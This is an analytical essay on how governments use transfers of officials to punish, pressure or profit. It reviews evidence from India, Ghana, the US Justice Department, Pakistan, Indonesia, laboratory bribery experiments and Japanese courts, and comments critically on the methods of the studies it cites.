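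In *Social Proximity and Bureaucrat Performance*, Xu, Bertrand and Burgess used India's rule for allocating recruits to states to compare officers posted to their home states with others. People perceived the home officers as more corrupt and less able to resist illegitimate political pressure. The paper attributes this pattern to social ties, and it also found that incoming chief ministers favour home officers from their own home district for promotion. One would expect the same pattern if home officers had more to lose from a move to a distant part of the state, but an officer may give way to a politician out of friendship rather than fear.

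The same preferences may affect the places that officials try to avoid. Agnihotri argues in *Transfer preferences of bureaucrats and spatial disparities in local state presence* that mid-level officials' preferences about where to work are an important reason why citizens find the state attentive in some areas and absent in others. If politicians also use unpopular areas as punishment posts, those areas will tend to get officials who want to leave.

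### Officials and contractors in Ghana

The best evidence on threats comes from local governments in Ghana. *Unprincipled principals* (Brierley, 2020) argues that politicians who need campaign money use the threat of transfer to make officials help them take it from public funds. Brierley's doctoral thesis, *Politicians and Bureaucrats* (2017), contains an earlier version of the study and gives the fullest account of the survey and interviews.

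At the time, Ghana had 216 local governments, each headed by a District Chief Executive, whom Brierley calls a mayor. The president appoints the mayors, and all of them belong to the ruling party. A mayor cannot dismiss an official who resists him, but he can ask the regional minister, another government appointee, to authorise a transfer within the region. The Local Government Service in the capital, Accra, decides on moves between regions, and mayors usually find it harder to reach. How easily a mayor can have someone moved therefore depends on his connections.

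Mayors need officials' help to rig a contract. The law requires at least three bids for a building project. Officials told Brierley that one way round this was to print only three sets of application documents and sell them all to the mayor's favoured contractor. The contractor then submitted three bids in the names of his own or his friends' companies. Another way to rig the contract was to give him the government's internal cost estimate, so that he could bid lower than competitors who had to guess. After winning, he would say that the price of materials had gone up and ask for more money.

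In the first scheme, the procurement officer has to withhold the documents, and the budget officer, the planning officer and the district engineer are likely to notice. In the second, officials who evaluate the bids will recognise a leaked estimate. So the mayor has to keep several people quiet, most of whom gain little or nothing from the fraud. A credible threat costs him very little, whereas bribing them all would be expensive.

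Brierley's interviewees said that an official sent to a rural district often lives there alone during the week, because the schools are poor and a spouse may not find steady work. The family then pays for two homes. They also said that mayors in the same region talk to one another, so an official who has refused one gets a reputation. One official described the result: "You crawl back into your shell." Some mayors would not accept such an official, who could then wait weeks or months for work. In the condition above, refusing a mayor lowers A because it makes the next post worse than it would otherwise be.

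For a survey between December 2015 and January 2016, Brierley's team interviewed 864 senior officials, ten to twelve in each of 80 local governments chosen at random from the 128 in five regions. The officials held posts such as engineer, auditor and procurement officer. Almost four in five said a transfer could come at any time, and 61% said transfers were more likely in the years after an election.

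The main question was whether contracts in the district went to contractors who were likely to give part of the money to the ruling party's election campaign. Few officials would admit that to a stranger, so each of them secretly rolled a die before answering. Those who rolled a one had to say yes, those who rolled a six had to say no, and everyone else was to tell the truth. The interviewer never saw the die and could not know whether a yes was honest, but Brierley could still estimate the share of honest yes answers in the whole group. If y is the share of officials who said yes, and z is the share for whom yes was the true answer, then

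y = 1/6 + (4/6) × z, which gives z = (y − 1/6) ÷ (4/6).

Brierley used this method to estimate that 46% of officials would truthfully have answered yes. She also asked each official how much influence the mayor had over transfers. *Procurement mismanagement and the politicisation of bureaucratic transfers in Ghana* (Brierley 2018) breaks down the yes-or-no answers by level of influence. Those figures seem to be uncorrected for the die, because correcting their total gives the same 46%. The last column of the table gives the corrected figure for each group.

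| Mayor's influence over transfers | Officials | Answered yes | Yes, after correcting for the die |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 34.3% | 26% |
| Not a lot | 38 | 36.8% | 30% |
| Some | 217 | 48.4% | 48% |
| A lot | 472 | 49.8% | 50% |

Brierley then adjusted for officials' sex, education and length of service, and for region, population and poverty. The predicted share reporting corruption was 28% where the mayor had no influence over transfers and 52% where he had a lot. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain because only 70 officials said the mayor had no influence. The margin of error for that group alone is about 17 points either way.

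It is harder to show that the threat of transfer causes the corruption. Both answers came from the same person in the same interview, and an official who distrusts the mayor may assume the worst about him in both. Brierley considered a related possibility, that more perceptive officials notice both the mayor's influence and the rigged contracts. Accounting for whether officials sat on the procurement committee did not remove the link, and neither did accounting for whether the mayor had run for a parliamentary nomination, which might make him both better connected and more in need of money. These checks help, but they do not rule out that a general dislike of the mayor explains both answers.

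The survey measures how many officials believe the practice exists where they work, not how many take part, although Brierley sometimes describes the 46% as officials who engage in corruption. The question was about what happened in the district, so an honest auditor who knew about a rigged contract would also have said yes.

If the threat of a transfer works because officials want to stay where they are, a mayor's influence should matter more in prosperous towns, where officials have more to lose by moving. Brierley found a stronger link in the larger, more urban municipalities than in other districts, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the result is compatible with the theory but adds little support to it.

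In her last test, she asked officials about the threat itself. She gave half of them a list of three possible reasons for a transfer and asked only how many were likely. The reasons were that another district needed the official's skills, that the official had a bad relationship with the mayor, and that the official disliked the area. The other half saw the same list plus a fourth reason, that the official had tried to expose misconduct. The average answer was 1.91 in the first group and 2.49 in the second. Because officials were assigned to the lists at random, the difference of 0.58 implies that about 58% of them thought trying to expose misconduct was likely to get someone transferred. The true share may be higher, because answering "four" would have revealed an official's view of the fourth reason, and some may have given a lower number to avoid that.

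This finding is about what officials believe, not how many whistleblowers mayors have moved. A threat depends on the belief, because p in the condition is the chance of a transfer as the official sees it. An official who wrongly believes that her mayor can have her moved will behave as if he could.

Some officials fight a transfer and win. The International Growth Centre's *Local government corruption in Ghana* describes a police officer who tried in 2017 to close an unlicensed broadcasting company. A member of parliament who had received money from the company tried to have him sent to a remote area. The officer hired a lawyer and persuaded the president's advisory board to revoke the transfer. A successful appeal like this lowers p for everyone who hears about it, though an official who needs a lawyer to keep a post is still worse off for refusing.

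### An official who keeps refusing

The threat of a transfer fails against an official who would rather accept any transfer than give in. Ashok Khemka, an IAS officer in the northern state of Haryana who had 57 postings in 34 years, seems to have been such an official. He became nationally known in 2012, when he cancelled the "mutation", a step in the transfer of land ownership, for a deal linked to Robert Vadra. PTI's *IAS officer Ashok Khemka superannuates* (2025) notes that Vadra is the son-in-law of Sonia Gandhi, a leader of the Congress party, which then governed Haryana.

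Khemka fared little better under the Bharatiya Janata Party's state government, which removed him as transport commissioner after only four months, according to News Arena India. He returned to the transport department almost ten years later, in December 2024, from the department of Printing and Stationery. PTI's *With just 5 months to retire IAS officer Khemka finally posted* (2024) calls transport his first "significant" department in many years. He was due to retire the following April.

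All these transfers apparently failed to change how he behaved. The Tribune's *Khemka to retire today* describes him as steadfast against corruption to the end of his career. He also kept his rank, retiring as an additional chief secretary, close to the top of the state's administration. After enough transfers, a government has little left to threaten an officer with. The head of Printing and Stationery cannot be sent to a much worse post, and an officer who expects to be moved within months whatever he does has little reason to please anyone in order to stay.

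But a government can get much of what it wants without changing an officer's mind. If he blocks a deal, the government can transfer him and let his successor decide the next one. Four months is hardly long enough to understand a transport department, let alone reform it, and an officer in charge of stationery makes few decisions that a powerful person would care about. The transfers limited what Khemka could achieve by being honest. Other officers in Haryana could also see how a refusal might affect their careers, though we can't tell from his record how many gave way as a result.

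Khemka's total of 57 overstates how often he was punished, because senior officers in Haryana move often anyway. At the state average of 11 months per posting, an officer would have about 37 postings in 34 years. Khemka moved about one and a half times as often, which is still a lot. He is also famous because he kept refusing to give in. An officer who gave in after the second transfer would have had a more ordinary career, and no newspaper would have counted the posts when it ended.

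### Reassignments at the United States Justice Department

A transfer can also push an official out of government. In January 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the Justice Department reassigned some of its most senior career officials, who normally stay in their jobs when the presidency changes hands. CBS News reported that James McHenry, the acting attorney general, emailed them about their transfer to a new Sanctuary Cities Enforcement Working Group. Sanctuary cities present themselves as safe havens for undocumented immigrants. The officials had 15 days to accept the transfer or resign.

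Goudsward and Lynch reported for Reuters that about 20 lawyers were reassigned across the department, several of them to the new group. One of the officials, in an account published by Justice Connection, counted more than 15 sent to the group and wrote, "We do not know why we were reassigned." Those reassigned included the two most senior career lawyers in the National Security Division and the head of the public corruption section. King (2025) reported in *DOJ environment section chiefs reassigned to work on immigration* that they also included at least four section leaders from the environment division.

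The government did give a reason for creating the group. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported DOJ creates new Office of Sanctuary Cities Enforcement* quotes a 21 January memo by Emil Bove, then the acting deputy attorney general. He wrote that the department's Civil Division would work with the group to identify state and local laws and policies "inconsistent with Executive Branch immigration initiatives" and, where appropriate, challenge them in court. A new administration may reasonably move lawyers to its own priorities, but the memo does not explain why the department staffed the group with specialists in national security, corruption and the environment.

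Many of them left. Corey Amundson, the head of the public corruption section, resigned at once, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Public Corruption Head Quits, Avoiding Trump Transfer* (2025). His office had recently charged lawmakers from both parties. Bradley Weinsheimer, the department's senior ethics official, accepted a government offer of deferred resignation instead of the transfer, a source told Reuters for *Senior Justice Department ethics official resigns over sidelining by Trump appointees* (2025). The department also reassigned McConnell, a senior immigration lawyer, who resigned too. His experience fit the group's work, but Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Immigration Veteran Resigns Over Sanctuary Group Transfer* described him as the first senior immigration official known to have received the order, after others with no immigration background.

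The lawyers who accepted the transfer did basic research on sanctuary policies, according to WJBC's *DOJ lawyers quit sanctuary cities task force* (2025). They had no part in the government's lawsuits against Los Angeles, New York and Denver. Some called their office the "VIP rubber room", after the rooms where New York City paid teachers accused of misconduct to sit idle. The last of them had quit by the end of August 2025, according to Raw Story's *DOJ attorneys bolt after being forced to work on 'sham' anti-immigrant team*, which relayed a Washington Post report.

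The description of the work comes from people who resented the move, so it may be partly unfair. But the government did go to court over sanctuary cities, and by their account it didn't use the experienced lawyers it had assigned to the subject. That is hard to reconcile with the purpose in Bove's memo. It would make more sense if the aim was to remove these officials from their old jobs, though no published order gives that reason.

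These reports do not describe anyone asking the lawyers for a favour in return for staying, so this was not the kind of threat Ghanaian officials described. The threat condition still helps to explain why so many resigned. An official who can leave the government does not have to take the bad post, so A is the value of the best alternative available, including a job elsewhere. A senior federal lawyer can probably find good work outside government, while a tehsildar whose expertise is in local land records may have nowhere comparable to go. The lawyer therefore loses less by refusing, but her resignation leaves the administration free to fill her old post.

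## Selling posts and sharing the proceeds

Some posts let an official collect bribes, and whoever controls transfers can charge for those posts. An official who buys one then has to recover the price from the public. Robert Wade, who studied canal irrigation in a south Indian state, described this trade in 1982 and 1985, and later researchers have based statistical tests on his account.

Wade wrote about engineers in the state's Irrigation Department, not IAS officers. The department built, ran and maintained the systems that watered almost all the canal-irrigated land, so most farmers there had no other source of canal water.

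### Water, contracts and elections

The engineers earned illicit income from farmers, who paid them for water, and from contractors, who gave them a share of the money for maintenance work.

Farmers paid bribes because an engineer could cut off their water, or threaten to. Sometimes a rumour of a shortage was enough to make them pay. When the executive engineer warned that water would be short in the second growing season, farmers were liable to take the warning as a signal to start offering bribes. Engineers therefore gained from keeping farmers uncertain about their water, although part of their job was to reduce that uncertainty.

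Wade quotes figures for contracts from elsewhere in India. Witnesses told the Santhanam Committee, a government inquiry into corruption that reported in 1964, that contractors on public works usually handed over 7% to 11% of a contract's value. In a 1979 study of the Kosi canals in Bihar, Pant found that out of every 100 rupees billed, contractors paid about 30 to supervisors and their superiors and 10 to office staff. They kept 10 to 20 as profit, which left 40 to 50 for the canal. Pant also heard that engineers paid "huge amounts of money" to move from design or survey offices, which had no such works to profit from, to units that did.

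In Wade's account, the engineers passed part of this income to senior officers and politicians. Politicians could raise money by selling posts directly. They could also remove an engineer who resisted their demands for money or refused favours to the contractors who supported them.

Politicians needed the money for elections. People in Wade's area said that a man needed at least 100,000 rupees to make standing for the state legislature worth considering, except perhaps in seats reserved for disadvantaged castes. In 1981, even a serious candidate for village head had to expect to spend 30,000 to 50,000 rupees in an average-sized village if anyone stood against him. Candidates commonly bought votes. Ministers might also have to pay the chief minister for the portfolio they wanted, so the trade in posts may have reached the cabinet.

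The money went from farmers and the public works budget to engineers, then to politicians, who passed it to voters as short-term favours. Some of it returned to the public this way, but auditors could not check it and the government could not spend it on its programmes.

Wade thought the system helped explain why the canals performed badly. Engineers could make plenty of money without running the canals well, and they had reason to oppose reforms that weakened their control over water. In one southern state, the irrigation department fought a new agency created at the World Bank's prompting to improve the existing canals.

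Bribes sometimes made a canal both fairer and more productive, but Wade's strong impression was that this happened too rarely to make up for the general uncertainty. It happened when villages at the far end got water during a shortage only because they had paid staff to work harder to bring it, and villages upstream lost no crops as a result. Wade also did not think that shutting politicians out would solve the problem, since farmers might then face worse extortion from the engineers.

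### Why short postings suit the seller

Suppose a post brings an engineer 10,000 rupees a month in bribes. If engineers could pay the full value of a posting in advance, the politician selling it would gain nothing by shortening it. He would collect 120,000 rupees a year whether he sold two years to one engineer for 240,000 or sold each year to a different engineer for 120,000.

But an engineer has to find the money before he collects any bribes, and no bank will lend against future bribes. Say he can raise only 100,000 rupees from savings and relatives. The table uses these invented numbers to compare three lengths of posting.

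| Length of posting | Bribes over the posting | Price paid | Politician's income per year | Engineer's gain per year | Monthly bribes needed to recover the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 240,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 70,000 | about 4,200 |
| 12 months | 120,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | about 8,300 |
| 6 months | 60,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The total is the same in every row, but the politician gets more of it when postings are short. The engineer then has to collect bribes faster to recover what he paid.

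The engineer may not know how long he will keep the post, either. No court will enforce an illegal sale, so a politician can sell a two-year posting and resell it after six months. An engineer who paid 100,000 rupees would need to have collected nearly 16,700 a month by then to break even. And a new minister has no reason to honour his predecessor's sales. The engineer's safest course is to collect as much as he can early, even if farmers stop believing his warnings or a neglected channel fails after he leaves.

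Politicians can't keep shortening postings, because a new engineer needs time to learn which villages will pay and which contractors he can trust, and buyers will offer less once they expect the seller to cheat them. Still, frequent transfers damage the sale of posts less than they damage control by threats, because an official may pay for even a few profitable months.

### What an account of one department can show

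Wade relied on local observation and on what people in the area told him about payments, and he presents some of his conclusions as impressions. These methods are well suited to studying a secret system. A survey could have counted bribes to engineers without revealing that engineers shared them with the people who controlled their postings. But an engineer who takes bribes has an obvious reason to say that a minister made him do it, so local accounts may exaggerate how much went to politicians.

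Other evidence supports parts of the account. In 1991 the water resources minister told India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1991), that a World Bank review had contrasted irrigation staff's modest pay with what they could gain by colluding with contractors or collecting money from farmers for water. Wade described the same two sources of income, although the Bank's reviewers may have known his work.

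There is also some direct evidence on contracts from Pakistan. For a doctoral thesis on the department that builds water supply projects in Punjab province, Shahid (2018) obtained 28 contractors' internal records of the bribes they had paid. The size of the bribes depended heavily on whether firms had competed for the contract or the engineer in charge had effectively chosen the winner. An engineer's post is therefore worth more when the engineer can choose the winner, and a politician could charge more for it.

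Organised payment systems of this kind can outlast the government they formed under. *Institutionalised corruption in Indonesian irrigation* (Suhardiman and Mollinga, 2016) traces one in Indonesia's irrigation agency that took shape under President Suharto's New Order government and continued after his fall.

Wade believed that similar practices existed in other Indian departments, even apparently clean ones such as Agriculture and Labour Welfare, but he did not set out the evidence. Irrigation may be unusually lucrative for corrupt officials, because the department spends a lot on construction and a farmer whose crop is drying out will pay quickly. Wade's account shows how a market in posts can work, but not how many departments had one or whether IAS officers also paid for their posts.

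### Foreign investment and transfers

In 2005 India's central government removed its barriers to foreign investors in 110 industries, which allowed researchers to test part of the theory on IAS officers. Ownership limits had previously forced multinationals into joint ventures with local firms. By 2008 foreign firms' new spending had nearly tripled, with the growth concentrated in six states. A company that builds a factory needs land, electricity, water and permits, and the district administration has a say in most of these. Officers in the affected districts suddenly had more opportunities to ask for bribes.

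*Bartering Bureaucrats* (Helms, Pandya and Sekhri, 2022) examines how politicians responded. A chief minister who wanted growth would be expected to send capable officers to these districts, while one who wanted a share of the bribes would be expected to send officers who would cooperate.

They used the way each officer had joined the IAS as a rough sign of who would cooperate. Officers promoted from a state's own civil service owe their place to the chief minister's nomination and have limited prospects of rising much further, so they have less to gain from impressing senior bureaucrats, and more from loyalty to a politician, than officers recruited by examination. They also tend to have weaker academic records: 20% had first-class degrees, compared with 80% of those recruited by examination.

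The study compares the change in transfers in districts exposed to foreign investment with the change elsewhere. Suppose the yearly chance of a transfer for promoted officers rose from 50% to 65% in exposed districts and from 50% to 54% in others. The method would treat the 4-point rise as the national trend and attribute the remaining 11 points to investment. This accounts for national trends and lasting differences between districts, but not for anything else that changed in the exposed states at about the same time.

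To deal with that problem, Helms and his co-authors made a second estimate. They used the old restrictions to measure how exposed each district was to the reform, and counted only the investment that this exposure predicted. The estimate is more convincing if there was no other reason for transfers to change after 2005 in districts with many formerly restricted industries.

They found that turnover rose in exposed districts and that promoted officers accounted for the rise. The rise was concentrated in more corrupt states and in districts whose investment came from more corrupt countries. They found no statistically significant change among officers with better education or examination ranks. A later version, *Foreign Direct Investment Increases Bureaucratic Corruption* (Helms, Pandya and Sekhri, 2025), reports that after the reform, "corruption-prone" officers in exposed districts were 17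 percentage points more likely to be transferred than their colleagues.

A "corruption-prone" officer here is one with weaker incentives to resist political pressure, not necessarily one caught taking a bribe. The term in the 2022 draft was "loyal". The study uses data on transfers, and its evidence of corruption is which officers moved and where.

Corruption-prone officers in exposed districts also became more likely to be appointed district magistrate, which Helms and colleagues call the most lucrative post in the district. The transfers were therefore probably not meant to keep distrusted officers away from foreign companies, since a government trying to protect investors would be unlikely to put those officers in charge.

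It is harder to rule out that promoted officers were useful. They had worked in the state's administration for years before joining the IAS, and would probably know how to settle a land dispute or get a power line built. In their 2022 draft, Helms and colleagues tested whether local knowledge could explain the result by looking at officers recruited by examination who were serving in their home states, and found no change in their turnover. But growing up in a state is a poor substitute for years of work in its land offices, so this test only partly answers the objection.

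### Did politicians get richer?

If politicians were moving officers to share in the bribes, some of the money should have reached the politicians. The 2025 version therefore compares candidates who narrowly won seats in exposed districts with those who narrowly lost. Both groups lived through the same local boom, and close winners and losers are probably similar. Winners' assets grew 24% faster than those of runners-up, but only if the winners belonged to the state's ruling coalition, which controls transfers, and many of the officers in their district were corruption-prone. The extra wealth was mostly in liquid assets, which are easier than land to build up from cash payments.

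This is better evidence for Wade's theory than the transfers alone, because a general boom would also enrich legislators without influence over postings. Legislators in the ruling coalition may have other ways to profit, such as steering contracts to friends, but these should depend less on which officers work in the district. The result rests on a narrow group of politicians, so its direction is more certain than the 24% figure.

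The companies' own reports are consistent with this. In World Bank surveys, majority-foreign-owned firms became more likely to report demands for informal payments after 2005, while there was no change among domestic firms and those with a minority foreign stake. A general rise in corruption is therefore an unlikely explanation. However, the reform also changed which foreign firms came to India, and the newcomers may have been easier targets or more willing to complain.

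In the 2025 paper, Helms and colleagues plot foreign investment next to Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index and write that corruption closely tracked investment. But higher scores on the index mean less perceived corruption, so the rise in India's score after 2005 indicates that perceived corruption fell. The comparison therefore doesn't support the paper's district results, though it does little to weaken them, because the index covers the whole country and every kind of corruption.

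### What officers' property records add

Chaudhary and Yuan examined whether officers themselves gained from a good post. IAS officers must file a yearly return of the land and buildings that they and their dependants own. The economists digitised 31,079 returns from 5,169 officers, covering 2011 to 2019, and matched them to career histories. They then used Iyer and Mani's list of important posts to compare the property of officers who moved to an important department with that of officers who had not, before and after the move.

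After the move, the value of an officer's property was on average about 53% higher than it would otherwise have been. Over an average of four and a half years, that is 10% of extra growth a year. The number of properties was almost 20% higher. The gap in value grew from 21% in the year of the move to 163% six years later. The two groups' holdings had followed similar paths before the move, which makes it less likely that the good posts went to officers who were already getting richer.

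Pay can't explain much of this, because salaries rose by less than 1% with the move. When Chaudhary and Yuan accounted for promotions and pay, the effect on property values shrank by about a quarter. The increase also appeared among officers who already owned at least two properties, so these were not mostly people buying a first home.

The main reason to suspect bribery is that officials' property gains varied by department. Chaudhary and Yuan used a survey of people who had paid bribes to identify corruption-prone departments: Finance, Urban Development, district administration and the department that collects excise and sales taxes. Property grew faster after moves to these departments, but they found no significant gain after moves to the other important posts. The effect was also larger in states where more households reported bribery, though the difference between these states and the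 others was only marginally significant.

The findings could still have honest explanations. An officer who expects to stay in a big city may borrow to buy a flat there, and the study counts the flat but not the loan. Chaudhary and Yuan had no house prices by district, so they allowed for different trends in each city where officers worked, and the result held. They also had no direct measure of political connections. An officer whose friends had just come to power might get both a better post and a good price on land, without using the post to get it.

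The figure of 10% a year is also less exact than it looks. At least one return in ten listed no property. Since zero has no logarithm, Chaudhary and Yuan added 0.01 rupees to every value before taking logs. On that scale, doubling the value of a house is a rise of 0.7, while going from nothing to the median holding of 5.2 million rupees is a rise of about 20. Their main estimate is 0.43, which an increase of only two percentage points in the share of officers who owned any property would be enough to produce. They still found an increase when they handled the zeros in other ways, including one that takes no logarithms of property values, so officers' holdings probably did grow faster. But a few officers who went from owning nothing to owning property, or the reverse, could have strongly affected the exact rate.

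Officers may also hide what they buy with bribes, which would make the true gain larger than the declared one. Another study that Chaudhary and Yuan cite found that district officials' median reported wealth fell 36% after an electronic payment reform made it harder to divert public money. Declared wealth therefore seems to include at least some illicit income.

These records don't show what officers paid for their posts. If politicians had charged every officer the full value of the bribes a post would bring, officers would have been no richer after the transfer. Their property grew, which suggests that they kept a good part of the money or that many of them got their posts without paying.

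## What rotation prevents, and what changes when someone chooses the moves

Frequent transfers did not stop the engineers in Wade's irrigation department from taking bribes, and may have made them collect the money faster. Yet many governments move officials to prevent bribery. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, describes customs services that regularly rotate staff between offices. In 1998 the German federal government ordered regular rotation in posts exposed to corruption. The reasoning behind these policies is sound, and laboratory experiments support it, but in those experiments nobody chose who moved where.

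### Why strangers are harder to bribe

Courts don't enforce bribes, so a contractor who pays an inspector to pass bad concrete has little recourse if she keeps the money and rejects the concrete anyway. If they expect to deal with each other for years, she has a reason to keep her word, because he will stop paying if she doesn't. She loses that reason when she is about to move, and a contractor who knows she is leaving has less reason to pay her.

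Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested this argument with University of Bonn students, who played firms and officials. In each round, a firm could offer an official a bribe of 1 to 9 talers, the experiment's currency. Making an offer cost the firm a further 2 talers. An official who accepted received three times the bribe. She then chose between an honest decision, which paid each of them 36 talers, and a manipulated one, which paid the firm 56 and her 30. The instructions were worded neutrally and never mentioned bribery.

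The table shows what each player earned if the firm offered 6 talers and the official accepted, compared with a round without a bribe.

| What happened | Firm | Official |
|---|---|---|
| No bribe, honest decision | 36 | 36 |
| Bribe, manipulated decision | 48 | 48 |
| Bribe, honest decision | 28 | 54 |

An official who takes a bribe and then decides honestly earns 6 talers more than one who keeps the bargain. But if the firm then stops bribing her, she loses 12 talers in every later round. So she does better by keeping the bargain if she thinks the chance of even one more like it is above 50%.

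The game modelled both the harm and the risks of corruption. A manipulated decision took 3 talers from each of the other 16 players in the session, so they lost more in total than the firm and the official could gain. Every accepted bribe also had a 0.3% chance of being discovered, in which case the firm and the official lost all their earnings and left the game.

Abbink and two colleagues had already run this game with 18 pairs of players who stayed together for all 30 rounds. In the new experiment, 54 students played it with a randomly drawn partner each round and could not tell who that partner was.

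| Result | Same partner throughout | Partner drawn at random each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered (talers) | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Rounds with a manipulated decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Average earnings per player per round (talers) | 29.59 | 32.22 |

Manipulated decisions fell by two-thirds, more than bribes did, because random matching changed how both firms and officials behaved. Firms offered nothing in two out of three rounds. Officials rejected bribes about as often as they did without rotation, but those who took the money were less likely to give the firm what it wanted.

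Later experiments also found that rotation made officials less corrupt, but they agree less about its effect on firms. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries returned favours less often when they played with strangers. German students playing firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning the favour. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, as one would expect if firms no longer feared being cheated. But under rotation officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer distorted decisions.

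Some bribery between strangers persisted in the Bonn experiment, and it also happens outside the laboratory. Abbink gives the example of cities that bribed members of the International Olympic Committee to win the Games, although a city and a member had no further dealings after the vote. The firms in his experiment also seemed to form a general opinion of officials. They tended to offer more after a round in which an official had favoured them, even though the next official was probably someone else.

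Real contractors can learn much more than that because they talk to one another, whereas Abbink's players knew nothing about what other pairs did. Where everyone knows that an engineer takes a certain percentage of each contract, a new engineer who follows the custom is not really a stranger to the contractors. Rotation probably works less well against this kind of organised corruption than against private arrangements between two people.

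Abbink warned that his figures do not predict how much a real policy would achieve. A government can't supply a new official for every meeting, and people in the same town soon find out who is in charge of permits. His experiment also left out the drawbacks of rotation, such as the need for training and the mistakes of officials new to the work.

The experiment also paired players at random, so there was no scheduler who could punish an honest official with a worse partner or keep a corrupt pair together in return for part of the bribe. Abbink therefore tested random rotation, which is quite different from a minister moving officials as he pleases.

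### Officers who serve in their home states

Rotation limits the ties an official forms in a posting, but it can't remove ties she already had. For that reason, imperial China barred magistrates from serving in their home districts, and French kings had a similar rule for royal officers. *Organization of the State* (Xu, Bertrand and Burgess, 2021, published version) examines whether such ties affect how well Indian Administrative Service officers perform when assigned to their home states.

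Under the rule that assigns recruits to states, recruits compete for a place in their home state mainly with others from the same state and caste category who join in the same year. A recruit with no such rival was about 23 percentage points more likely to be assigned to their home state than one with rivals. Having a rival in a given year is largely a matter of luck, so the economists could compare the two groups.

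To measure performance, interviewers asked 831 people who dealt with the service to rate officers from one to five. The raters, who included senior civil servants, politicians, business leaders and newspaper editors, gave more than 84,000 ratings of 1,472 officers in 2012 and 2013.

A simple comparison shows no difference in effectiveness between home officers and outsiders. But recruits with better examination results are more likely to be sent home, so home officers should do better. When the economists used the chance absence of rivals to correct for this, a home posting lowered an officer's effectiveness score by 0.28 points, about half the gap between officers who had been suspended and those who had not. Given the margin of error, the true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to twice as large.

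Home officers scored lower for resisting political pressure, the largest difference at 0.48 points, and for their attention to the poor. These scores are opinions, and people may simply expect a local officer to favour friends. Xu and his co-authors found similar results when they compared ratings by the same person. That comparison rules out differences in how harshly people judge, but not a prejudice that most of them share.

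The effect was concentrated in states with more corruption, such as Bihar and Rajasthan. In less corrupt states, home officers did as well as outsiders or slightly better. Local knowledge may help an officer everywhere, while local connections do the most damage where politicians and businesses already bend the rules.

The evidence on suspensions, most of which involve corruption scandals, is weaker. In 2012 home officers seemed more likely to be suspended, but the difference was significant only by a lenient standard. From 1980 to 2019 there was no difference on average, although home officers were suspended more often than outsiders in the more corrupt states. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that even there, some suspensions may have been political retaliation against officers with local party ties.

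These results support keeping officials away from their home areas, at least where corruption is common. They don't support frequent transfers, because they concern a single assignment for life. Home officers and outsiders both moved often within their states, yet the difference between them remained.

The gap in ratings between home officers and outsiders did not close with seniority, and it was largest among officers with more than thirty years of service. If long service in a state created the same ties as growing up there, outsiders should have come to resemble home officers over their careers. This is only indirect evidence about ties formed at work, since senior officers also have more power to misuse. But it does not support the idea that officers need to move every year or two to stay honest.

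### Japanese judges

Japanese judges move at fairly regular intervals, but administrators choose where they go. In *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?*, Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2001) describe judges who join the courts in their late twenties and change posts about every three years. A typical judge might start in the Osaka District Court, then move to a higher court in another city, a family court branch in the provinces and later the Ministry of Justice in Tokyo. The moves are meant partly to make it harder for organised crime to corrupt judges, which is the usual argument for rotation.

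The Secretariat, the administrative office of the courts, decides where each judge serves. Career judges run it under the Supreme Court, whose justices the cabinet appoints. The conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) controlled the cabinet almost continuously from 1955 to 1993. It had no direct power over postings, but it could appoint Supreme Court justices it trusted and leave them to supervise the Secretariat.

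Most judges want to work in Tokyo or, failing that, Osaka. They value administrative duties and find it embarrassing to serve in a small branch office. The Constitution forbids the Secretariat from cutting a judge's pay, but the Secretariat can promote him slowly and send him to one branch office after another.

Critics on the left had long pointed to individual judges whose careers suffered after they ruled against the government. But Ramseyer and Rasmusen note elsewhere that in any single case, the administrators could blame the judge's poor judgment, low intelligence or bad luck. Royappa had the same problem in the Indian Supreme Court. Ramseyer and Rasmusen avoided this problem by comparing the later postings of many judges who had decided similar cases differently.

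For each judge, they calculated how much of the next ten years he spent in prestigious posts and how much in branch offices. They allowed for his seniority, university, examination record, output of published opinions and membership of a left-wing lawyers' group. In most tests they also allowed for the quality of his posts before the ruling, so that a judge whose career was already going badly would not be counted as punished.

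The first set of cases was about Article 9 of the Constitution, which says that Japan will never maintain armed forces. Of the 47 judges who ruled on the article, five held that Japan's military or the American bases there were unconstitutional. These five later held fewer prestigious posts than their colleagues but did not spend significantly more time in branch offices. The finding about prestigious posts is fragile because there were so few judges. It is statistically significant only because Ramseyer and Rasmusen tested only for harm, not for a difference in either direction, and it loses significance in one of their alternative calculations.

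A second set of cases concerned electoral districts. For years the LDP depended on rural districts that had more seats than their population justified. Judges who struck down this arrangement before 1984 spent more of the next decade in branch offices. By the mid-1980s the party's leaders wanted to win over city voters and no longer needed the rural advantage. Judges who struck it down after that suffered no penalty.

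This timing is hard to explain if the Secretariat simply disliked judges who interfered in politics. But only seven of the 89 judges in these cases struck down the districts before the mid-1980s. About two of them did so before 1974, and the estimated penalty for these early rulings was so large that they may account for much of the result. The Supreme Court also changed its position at about the same time as the party's leaders did, so the Secretariat may have been punishing judges for departing from the Court's view, as many court administrations might.

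The third set of cases fits that explanation less well. In the 1960s, 130 judges in the sample ruled on requests for orders to halt a government action until a court decided the case. Judges who granted such orders against the national government later held fewer prestigious posts, while those who refused them held more and spent less time in branch offices. Rulings for or against local governments, many of which the LDP did not control, made no significant difference. Higher courts overturned only five of these orders, so the judges who granted them were not usually being penalized for a mistake that a higher court had corrected.

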